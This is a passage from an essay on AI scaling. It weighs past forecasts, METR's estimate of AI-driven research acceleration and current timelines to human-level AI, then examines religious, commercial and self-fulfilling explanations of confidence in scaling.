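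Output also rises less than workers think. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and called the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both estimates could still be right. If AI makes half the work in a project 12 times faster and the other half no faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast.

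None of these measures covers physical work. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a driver, so machines can do at least one demanding physical job. General-purpose robots are much further behind, and the planning Meta demonstrated with V-JEPA 2 works only for short, specific movements. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a single number for "human-level" would leave out most of what an employer wants to know.

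### Why a model can do the hard thing and fail the easy one

In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof stands, an AI system has helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. In the same issue, Mowshowitz called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, and many people can still write a better essay than these systems can.

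A model's success on a problem depends more on whether something can check its answers than on how few people can solve it. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and Lean will identify it. Another model answers routine customer emails correctly 95% of the time, with nobody checking, so it will send about 50 wrong answers in every 1,000. The first model looks superhuman and the second unreliable, although the second succeeds 95 times as often per attempt. Reinforcement learning widens the gap between tasks with checkable answers and those without, because it also works best where a program can check the answers.

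Easy work also often depends on information that isn't in the prompt. A mathematics problem usually states everything the solver needs, but an office task may depend on what a customer said last month or on a habit that nobody wrote down. An experienced employee finds the task easy because she has already learned these things, while a model starts with only the instructions. It may therefore fail the task even if it reasons well.

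Further training may not even out these differences. In early December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that the latest frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. He was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

### Whose predictions held?

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) quotes several predictions from both sides, including his own from 2022. The table adds some from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters").

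| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall", and the scaling laws might not hold | Wrong about ability, since the 50% horizon went from about 30 seconds to at least 16 hours in four years. His claim about "genuine comprehension" had no test |
| Forecasting Research Institute panels, 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 (experts' median) or 2035 (superforecasters' median) | Much too slow. Two companies' models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
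| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025 | Wrong by any broad test. GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI |
| Marc Andreessen, November 2024 | Models are "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" | Wrong. The 50% horizon rose from 40 minutes to about 12 hours by February 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | Too fast. The best models scored about 75% |
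| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI completes software tasks of several months by late 2026 | Far too fast on real work, by a factor of over 100 on Naam's figures |
| AI Futures Project's model, August 2026 | At most a 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times by November | Probably too slow, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right |

Marcus says that his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and he credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters. His argument has some support, since OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4, and reasoning models needed a new idea. But the essay gave no date and named no task that scaled models would still fail, so a reader in 2022 would have had trouble using it to predict anything, and one who took its title literally would have made poor predictions.

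He also counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who noticed the wall in late 2024. Nadella said only that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law, and that some scepticism was good, which was sensible advice but not a forecast.

Believers in scaling made their worst errors when predicting a date for general ability, while the sceptics and expert panels made theirs when forecasting results on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute now says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The panels' dates for AGI aren't necessarily too late by the same amount, because benchmark scores have risen faster than systems' ability to do the work the benchmarks represent.

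Some predictions are still open. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) called it unlikely that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. In early 2026, Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take about 5.4 more doublings. On METR's earlier trend of one doubling every four months, that would take almost 22 months, so models would reach month-long tasks around the start of 2028.

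### When do forecasters expect human-level ability?

Forecasters shortened their timelines considerably in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with little certainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If so, the recent acceleration comes from faster research, which weakens the claim that scale alone drives progress but supports the expectation that progress will continue.

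Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They also estimate when AI will be able to replace human AI researchers. Their full model, restricted to simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in employees' self-reported productivity gives mid-2028, and most of the other methods give dates in the second half of 2027.

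These definitions and dates cover most of the current range:

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
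| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a conversation test, two exams and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

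The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree AGI had arrived before 2100. Its survey and the Metaculus figures predate METR's report, so those forecasts may have changed since.

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. An AI system could replace AI researchers, whose experiments mostly run on computers, years before it could outperform lawyers, teachers and managers in every respect. But the AI Futures Project expects the first milestone to bring the others quickly, because automated researchers would improve AI much faster than people can. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the later milestones would follow so quickly. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone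 to turn them into superhuman researchers.

The evidence behind the shorter dates has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

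The AI Futures Project's own dates have also moved a great deal. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but a date that depends this much on one person's judgment should have a wide margin of error.

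Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks some forecasters have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. His estimate is easier to defend than a firm prediction for 2027, because the agents METR tested on the NanoGPT speedrun gained at most 1.5% and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

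## What part does quasi-religious language play in belief about scaling?

Forecasts of human-level AI within a few years remind some people of a sect waiting for the end of the world. Believers in scaling have encouraged the comparison by describing their confidence in religious terms, and critics use the same terms to discredit them. Scholars of religion instead aim to explain why stories about AI take the forms they do.

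### A "religious level of belief"

Altman used religious language about scaling in *How To Build The Future* (2024), an interview by the startup investor Y Combinator. He said OpenAI started from the beliefs that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) works and that it gets better with scale. His team was already sure that bigger networks did better, he said, but it took religious belief to think this "wasn't going to stop".

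Altman was describing a gap in the evidence. When OpenAI began work in 2016, it didn't yet know how predictable the gains from scale were. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements provided some of the missing evidence in 2020, and MacKenzie treats them as an empirical check on the founding belief. But they covered only the fall in loss, so anyone who expects ability to keep rising is still extrapolating. Altman acknowledged this in the interview, saying that "we could hit some unexpected wall".

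He also called OpenAI's starting beliefs "somewhat heretical". He said eminent researchers told the company that its view was mistaken and also bad to believe, because it might bring on another AI winter, a period when disappointed funders abandon the field. So some of the religious language describes how opponents of the view behaved.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is said to have led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* cites this story as a sign of mysticism. But sales teams and football supporters chant too, and chanting reveals more about morale than about how someone would respond to contrary evidence. Sutskever later responded to such evidence by saying that the supply of data had peaked and that the age of scaling was over.

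Some of Altman's other remarks have little to do with scaling. According to an engineer's report relayed by The Decoder, Altman told developers in London that he prayed "to be on God's side" and that work on these models felt like being "on the side of the angels". The first line is usually credited to Abraham Lincoln. Both remarks are about whether the work is good, and a scaling law could hold just as well for harmful work.

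The Free Press' *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* defends the people described as believers. People at Bay Area parties often joke that AI researchers are "building God", but nobody the writer has met means it literally. They use the word for systems far more powerful than today's, and AI workers tend to be less religious than other Americans. The article also rejects the idea that they are filling a gap left by lost faith. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the joke literally. But the writer explains that the joke refers to machines that might become "functionally omniscient or omnipotent", which is an extreme forecast even without religious language and needs evidence of its own.

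### Cults, sects and a conspiracy theory

In the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) argues that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything is a dream "unmoored from reality" and not a technology. He thinks that once readers see this, they will notice other parallels with conspiracy thinking.

Heaven is right that the target is often vague. A company that can choose among many definitions of AGI can announce its arrival or postpone it as it likes. According to Tech Policy Press, a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a test based on whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, which measures commercial success more than intelligence. But some definitions, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', are exact enough that a model can fail to meet them. The comparison with a conspiracy theory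 is also weak in one respect, because conspiracy theorists usually believe that powerful people are hiding something, while AI companies announce their aim and use it to raise money.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses the word "cult". She points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors before its June 2026 IPO depended heavily on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence, which she describes as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings. Many believers in scaling would reject that description. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI without mentioning sentience.

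Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, a Washington Post opinion piece, likens the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to the feuds of splinter sects. His main example is Yudkowsky, who as a teenager called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". This is good evidence that one influential person once treated AI as an ultimate purpose. Shullenberger also mentions that Yudkowsky never went to college, which is a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky as an expert, but his arguments have to be judged separately.

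Some critics use religious language to make a point about power. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) objects to "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people who voice the most fear of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Both criticisms could be right even if scaling works as its supporters expect.

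People inside the industry use the comparison too. Dnes.bg's *Създателите на ИИ се ужасяват от това, че се превръщат в Бог*, a Bulgarian article based partly on the New York Times, reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, dismissed talk of AGI as talk of creating God. He said he doesn't believe in AGI because he is a firm atheist. This argument fails because atheism gives no reason to doubt that a machine could do a lawyer's job. The article also reports that a US Defense Department official accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of having a God complex because he wanted to keep the company's models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Here the phrase meant little more than that Amodei thought too highly of himself.

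### Where the parallels hold and where they fail

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular books by Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others who expected people to copy their minds into machines, and found that the books share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both groups of writers divide the world into good and bad, expect a new world to replace it, and promise new bodies to the people who will live there. In the modern version, the body that ages and dies is bad and the machine is good. Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers win prestige and funding.

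Geraci's subjects wrote before large language models existed, and the scaling hypothesis does not require copying a mind. His account fits the hopes some people attach to scaling much better than the scaling laws themselves.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion and AI, has studied ordinary users as well as enthusiasts. In a 2020 study she collected tweets in which people called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", often because an online platform had brought them luck. She argues that religious ideas persist in societies that consider themselves secular. This could explain why people use religious language about a system that seems powerful and is hard to understand, whether or not it is as powerful as they think.

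Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes a typical prophecy of the end, in which a period of trials leads to a threat to humanity's survival and then a divine figure steps in. In the technological version, a breakthrough or a change in regulation replaces the divine figure. The table lists this with the other parallels.

| Element | Counterpart in belief about AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
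| Prophecy | Human-level AI is near, and machines will then improve themselves | Outsiders can measure some of the trends behind the forecast |
| Salvation | Abundance, cures for disease and, for some, life in a machine | A person can accept the scaling laws and expect none of this |
| Doom | People lose control of AI, unless a late breakthrough or new rules save them | A warning can lead people to prevent the disaster |
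| Conversion | Gwern came to accept the scaling hypothesis, and Yudkowsky turned from promoting superintelligence to opposing it | Gwern named the result responsible, GPT-3, and anyone can examine it |
| A date that moves | Forecasters revise when AGI will arrive | Some publish their reasons and move the date in both directions |

MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, makes less use of religion than his choice of quotation suggests. He repeats Altman's word and writes that "faith" in the scaling laws remains strong at OpenAI, but then turns to money. He suggests that companies keep scaling despite diminishing returns because they expect the winner to take most of the market, and because they hope a small improvement will suddenly produce general intelligence. Only the second reason resembles faith, and even that has some basis in the thresholds that researchers have found on particular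 tests.

### Does a belief's origin count against it?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In *Knowing Machines*, an earlier book on technical change, MacKenzie (1996) describes a rule that helps to avoid it: sociologists of science should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. In an example he borrows from the sociologist David Bloor, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier could look at the same burning chemicals, and Priestley would conclude that they were giving off a substance called phlogiston, while Lavoisier would conclude that they were taking in oxygen. Lavoisier was right, but he too had teachers, colleagues and a reputation to protect, and mentioning these influences doesn't refute his conclusion.

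The origin of a belief matters when we have no other evidence. If a bank's chief executive would call the bank sound whether or not it was, the statement is no evidence either way. In the same way, if OpenAI's staff would be confident in scaling regardless of the facts, their confidence should carry no weight with outsiders, though the loss curves and test results would still count as much as before.

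One passage in Altman's interview shows how a belief can become protected from evidence. He recalls that OpenAI's aim attracted good young researchers and the derision of "mediocre old people", which felt like a good sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ambitious research idea in ten succeeds, and that senior researchers deride half of the good ideas and 90% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 ideas, they will deride 50 good ones and 810 bad ones. A derided idea therefore has only about a 6% chance of success, compared with 10% for ideas overall. Derision could still make an idea a better investment by keeping competitors away, which would increase the reward if the idea works but not the chance that it will.

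### What would change their minds?

People who hold a belief as dogma keep it whatever happens. The classic study of this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and colleagues, about a small group who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954. It reports that some members became more eager to win converts after the flood failed to come, although archival research published in 2025 disputes this account.

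Musk comes closest to this pattern among the believers in rapid progress. He predicted AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. When that date passed, he said in January 2026 that it would arrive by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes its models. In 2025 it moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, both times for published reasons that readers can check. Those reasons include a good deal of personal judgment, but someone protecting a prophecy would have little reason to publish them.

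Altman is somewhere between the two. He has acknowledged that OpenAI might hit a wall, but he didn't describe what one would look like. In 2024 he suggested superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. When an interviewer asked about this, he called it a hope or a guess, and talked about the recent rate of progress continuing for "the next three or six or nine" years. A forecast with a range that wide will be hard to refute before the mid-2030s.

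Some sceptics do no better. In a 2022 podcast, LeCun said that no language model trained on text, however powerful, would ever learn that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering what would happen to the object. LeCun has kept his general view, and he can reply that a model may learn the answer to one famous question without understanding tables. That is possible, but it would mean the example was never a real test of his view.

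Marcus's essay on the wall made no claim that critics could test, but later in 2022 he challenged Musk to a bet. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029, including following a film's plot and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and said he would concede if AI could do three of them. The bet includes everything Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask of believers except an amount of compute. Chollet also made some concessions after o3's result on his puzzles.

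Willingness to revise therefore varies more from person to person than between the two camps. Calling all believers in scaling a cult hides the difference between Musk and the AI Futures Project, which matters to anyone deciding whose forecast to use.

### A wager on very large stakes

Maréchal describes an argument that because AGI would solve all of humanity's problems, developing it quickly is a moral imperative, whatever resources it takes. The argument resembles the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth more than anything a believer gives up on earth.

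With a finite reward, the calculation for scaling is:

expected gain = p × V − c

If success would be worth $100 trillion and the attempt costs $1 trillion, the expected return exceeds the cost as long as the probability of success is above 1%. If someone sets no limit on the value of success, any probability above zero is enough. An investor can therefore spend enormous sums on scaling while thinking that it will probably fail. Heavy spending is weak evidence of confidence, and the wager is no reason to raise an estimate of the probability of success.

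A traditional objection to Pascal's wager is that a different god might offer the same reward for different behaviour. Similarly, LeCun's world models, or methods that nobody has tried, might also lead to human-level AI. If the reward is the same whichever method succeeds, money should go wherever it adds most to the chance of success, so investors still have to estimate probabilities.

The other difficulty is that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. Suppose that success has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe worth minus $100 trillion and a 40% chance of bringing the full $100 trillion benefit. Its expected value is then 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or minus $20 trillion, before the cost of the attempt. If the assumed harm is unlimited, even a tiny chance of it is enough to forbid the attempt. The same reasoning can therefore justify unlimited spending or a total ban equally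 well, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment that appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did nothing to help create it. Singler compares it to Pascal's wager and treats it as a case of religious thinking among people who reject religion. Few people in AI seem to take the basilisk seriously, so it does little to explain why companies buy chips.

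Most serious arguments for scaling aren't Pascalian, because the people who make them don't think the probability of success is tiny. Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 30% is making an ordinary investment calculation with a large possible return. That estimate still needs support from the evidence about loss, ability and compute.

### Money and company

Commercial interest is the simplest rival explanation of the confidence, since a company raising money has good reason to sound sure of itself. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes evidence against a purely commercial explanation from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, Coxon warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that this was not a marketing stunt,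 and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express their fear in private.

Coxon reports that people sound more confident in private, whereas we would expect them to tone it down if their confidence were only a sales pitch. He is one person describing conversations that nobody else can check, and some readers suspected that his resignation was a publicity stunt, which Solnit takes as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry. His account is still useful evidence that the confidence is sincere. But sincere people can be wrong, and a large shareholding may make a conclusion easier to believe.

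Sceptics have commercial and professional interests too. LeCun and Hooker both run companies that depend on alternatives to ever larger language models, and academics who can't afford a large training run might hope that progress doesn't require one. Dismissing views because of such interests would rule out almost everyone in the debate.

Pascal advised readers who couldn't believe to go to mass and behave like believers until belief came. Working in a laboratory may produce belief in a similar way. Altman said in his interview that "no one is immune to peer pressure", and that the best anyone can do is pick good peers. He also said that OpenAI's open pursuit of AGI, when most researchers thought such talk absurd, attracted people who found it appealing. Staff recruited this way would be unusually confident from the first day, so agreement among 500 of them that scaling will work would be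 much less informative than 500 independent judgments.

Success stories are misleading for a related reason. Altman recommends "a fairly extreme level of conviction on one bet", and OpenAI's bet succeeded. But suppose 100 laboratories each stake everything on a different idea with a 5% chance of success. About five will succeed, and their founders will be able to credit their conviction in interviews. The other 95 had just as much conviction, but few people will interview them. Altman recalls that the research programme he ran before OpenAI "tried a lot of bad things too".

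### How a belief can help make itself true

Confidence in scaling can also help it succeed. In a 1996 book, MacKenzie describes this effect in the case of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on an advanced microchip doubles every year or two. He argues that the trend persisted partly because engineers and investors believed it would and planned accordingly. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, the Intel co-founder after whom the law is named came to a similar view, saying it had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

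MacKenzie gives an example from supercomputers, which people in the industry expected to become ten times faster every five years. The designer of the ETA10 decided that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that chips would improve about fourfold in time for the new machine, and he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors in parallel. The expectation set his target, but it also limited ambition, because a designer who aimed much higher would have faced higher costs and a greater risk of failure.

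Firms also act on what they expect other firms to do. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that making a chip depends on many companies that can't see one another's plans. A shared target lets them all prepare for the same date. Even chief executives feel bound by it because they believe their competitors do. MacKenzie found the same logic in weapons development, where people who thought more accurate missiles would be dangerous often didn't oppose them because they assumed nobody could stop the trend.

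In AI, the loop starts with investors, who expect larger models to be better and so pay for chips and data centres. Developers use these to train better models, and investors pay for more when they see the revenue and test results. In his September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman argued for building more compute because he expected the use of AI to grow even more astonishingly than it already had. MacKenzie cites a Citigroup estimate of $7.8 trillion of investment in AI between 2025 and 2030, more than the United States is likely to spend on defence in the same years.

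Belief mainly affects the first step in the case for scaling, the growth of inputs, and has no direct effect on what those inputs achieve. If the exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' law had been zero, extra compute would have produced no improvement, whatever the people who paid for it believed. Moore's law is also a more suitable target than human-level ability, because engineers can count the components on a chip and know roughly how to add more. By contrast, nobody knows which training run, if any, would produce a system that can do everything a person can.

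People can also adjust a prophecy to keep it true. Mody notes that the industry has repeatedly reformulated Moore's law to preserve its accuracy. Mollick (2006) reports that many people consider the law the best example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and finds the glowing praise for it misplaced. People do something similar when they extend "scaling" from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference compute. The wider meaning may be reasonable, but successes under it can't confirm a prediction about pretraining alone.

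In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades. MacKenzie uses this as his example of a failed prophecy. Belief was enough to get Concorde built, and it carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. But belief couldn't make the aircraft cheap to run or its sonic boom acceptable over land, and airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Belief in scaling could likewise get a data centre built that never earns back its cost.

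Believing in scaling doesn't produce good data either. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher whom MacKenzie interviewed for his 2026 essay, works on Maltese, which has about half a million native speakers. Much of the Maltese online is bad machine translation, so a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on a carefully chosen part.

OpenAI also started with conviction but without knowing what to scale. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalls that the early company had a strong sense of direction but no real action plan. Large language models were still a distant idea, and the team was trying to get programs to play video games. An early flip chart outlined the later recipe, a big model that learns without labelled data, followed by reinforcement learning, but it took years of experiments to find a version that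 worked.

A successful loop can also hide what the alternatives would have achieved. MacKenzie's book explains that a technology with an early lead attracts more research and more users, which improve it further while its rivals stay the same. Language models now receive far more money than any other approach. Although their lead is good evidence that they work, it is weak evidence that LeCun's method would have done worse with the same support.

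Doubt about scaling can also be self-fulfilling. In the textbook case, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes its customers withdraw their money, which causes the failure. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model developed with far fewer resources than its American rivals used, and MacKenzie writes that this briefly threatened to burst the investment bubble. If investors did lose confidence, compute would grow more slowly and so would the models' abilities, even if every scaling law still held. The slowdown would look like the wall that sceptics had predicted, and people would need data on how the models' loss changes with compute to tell the two apart.
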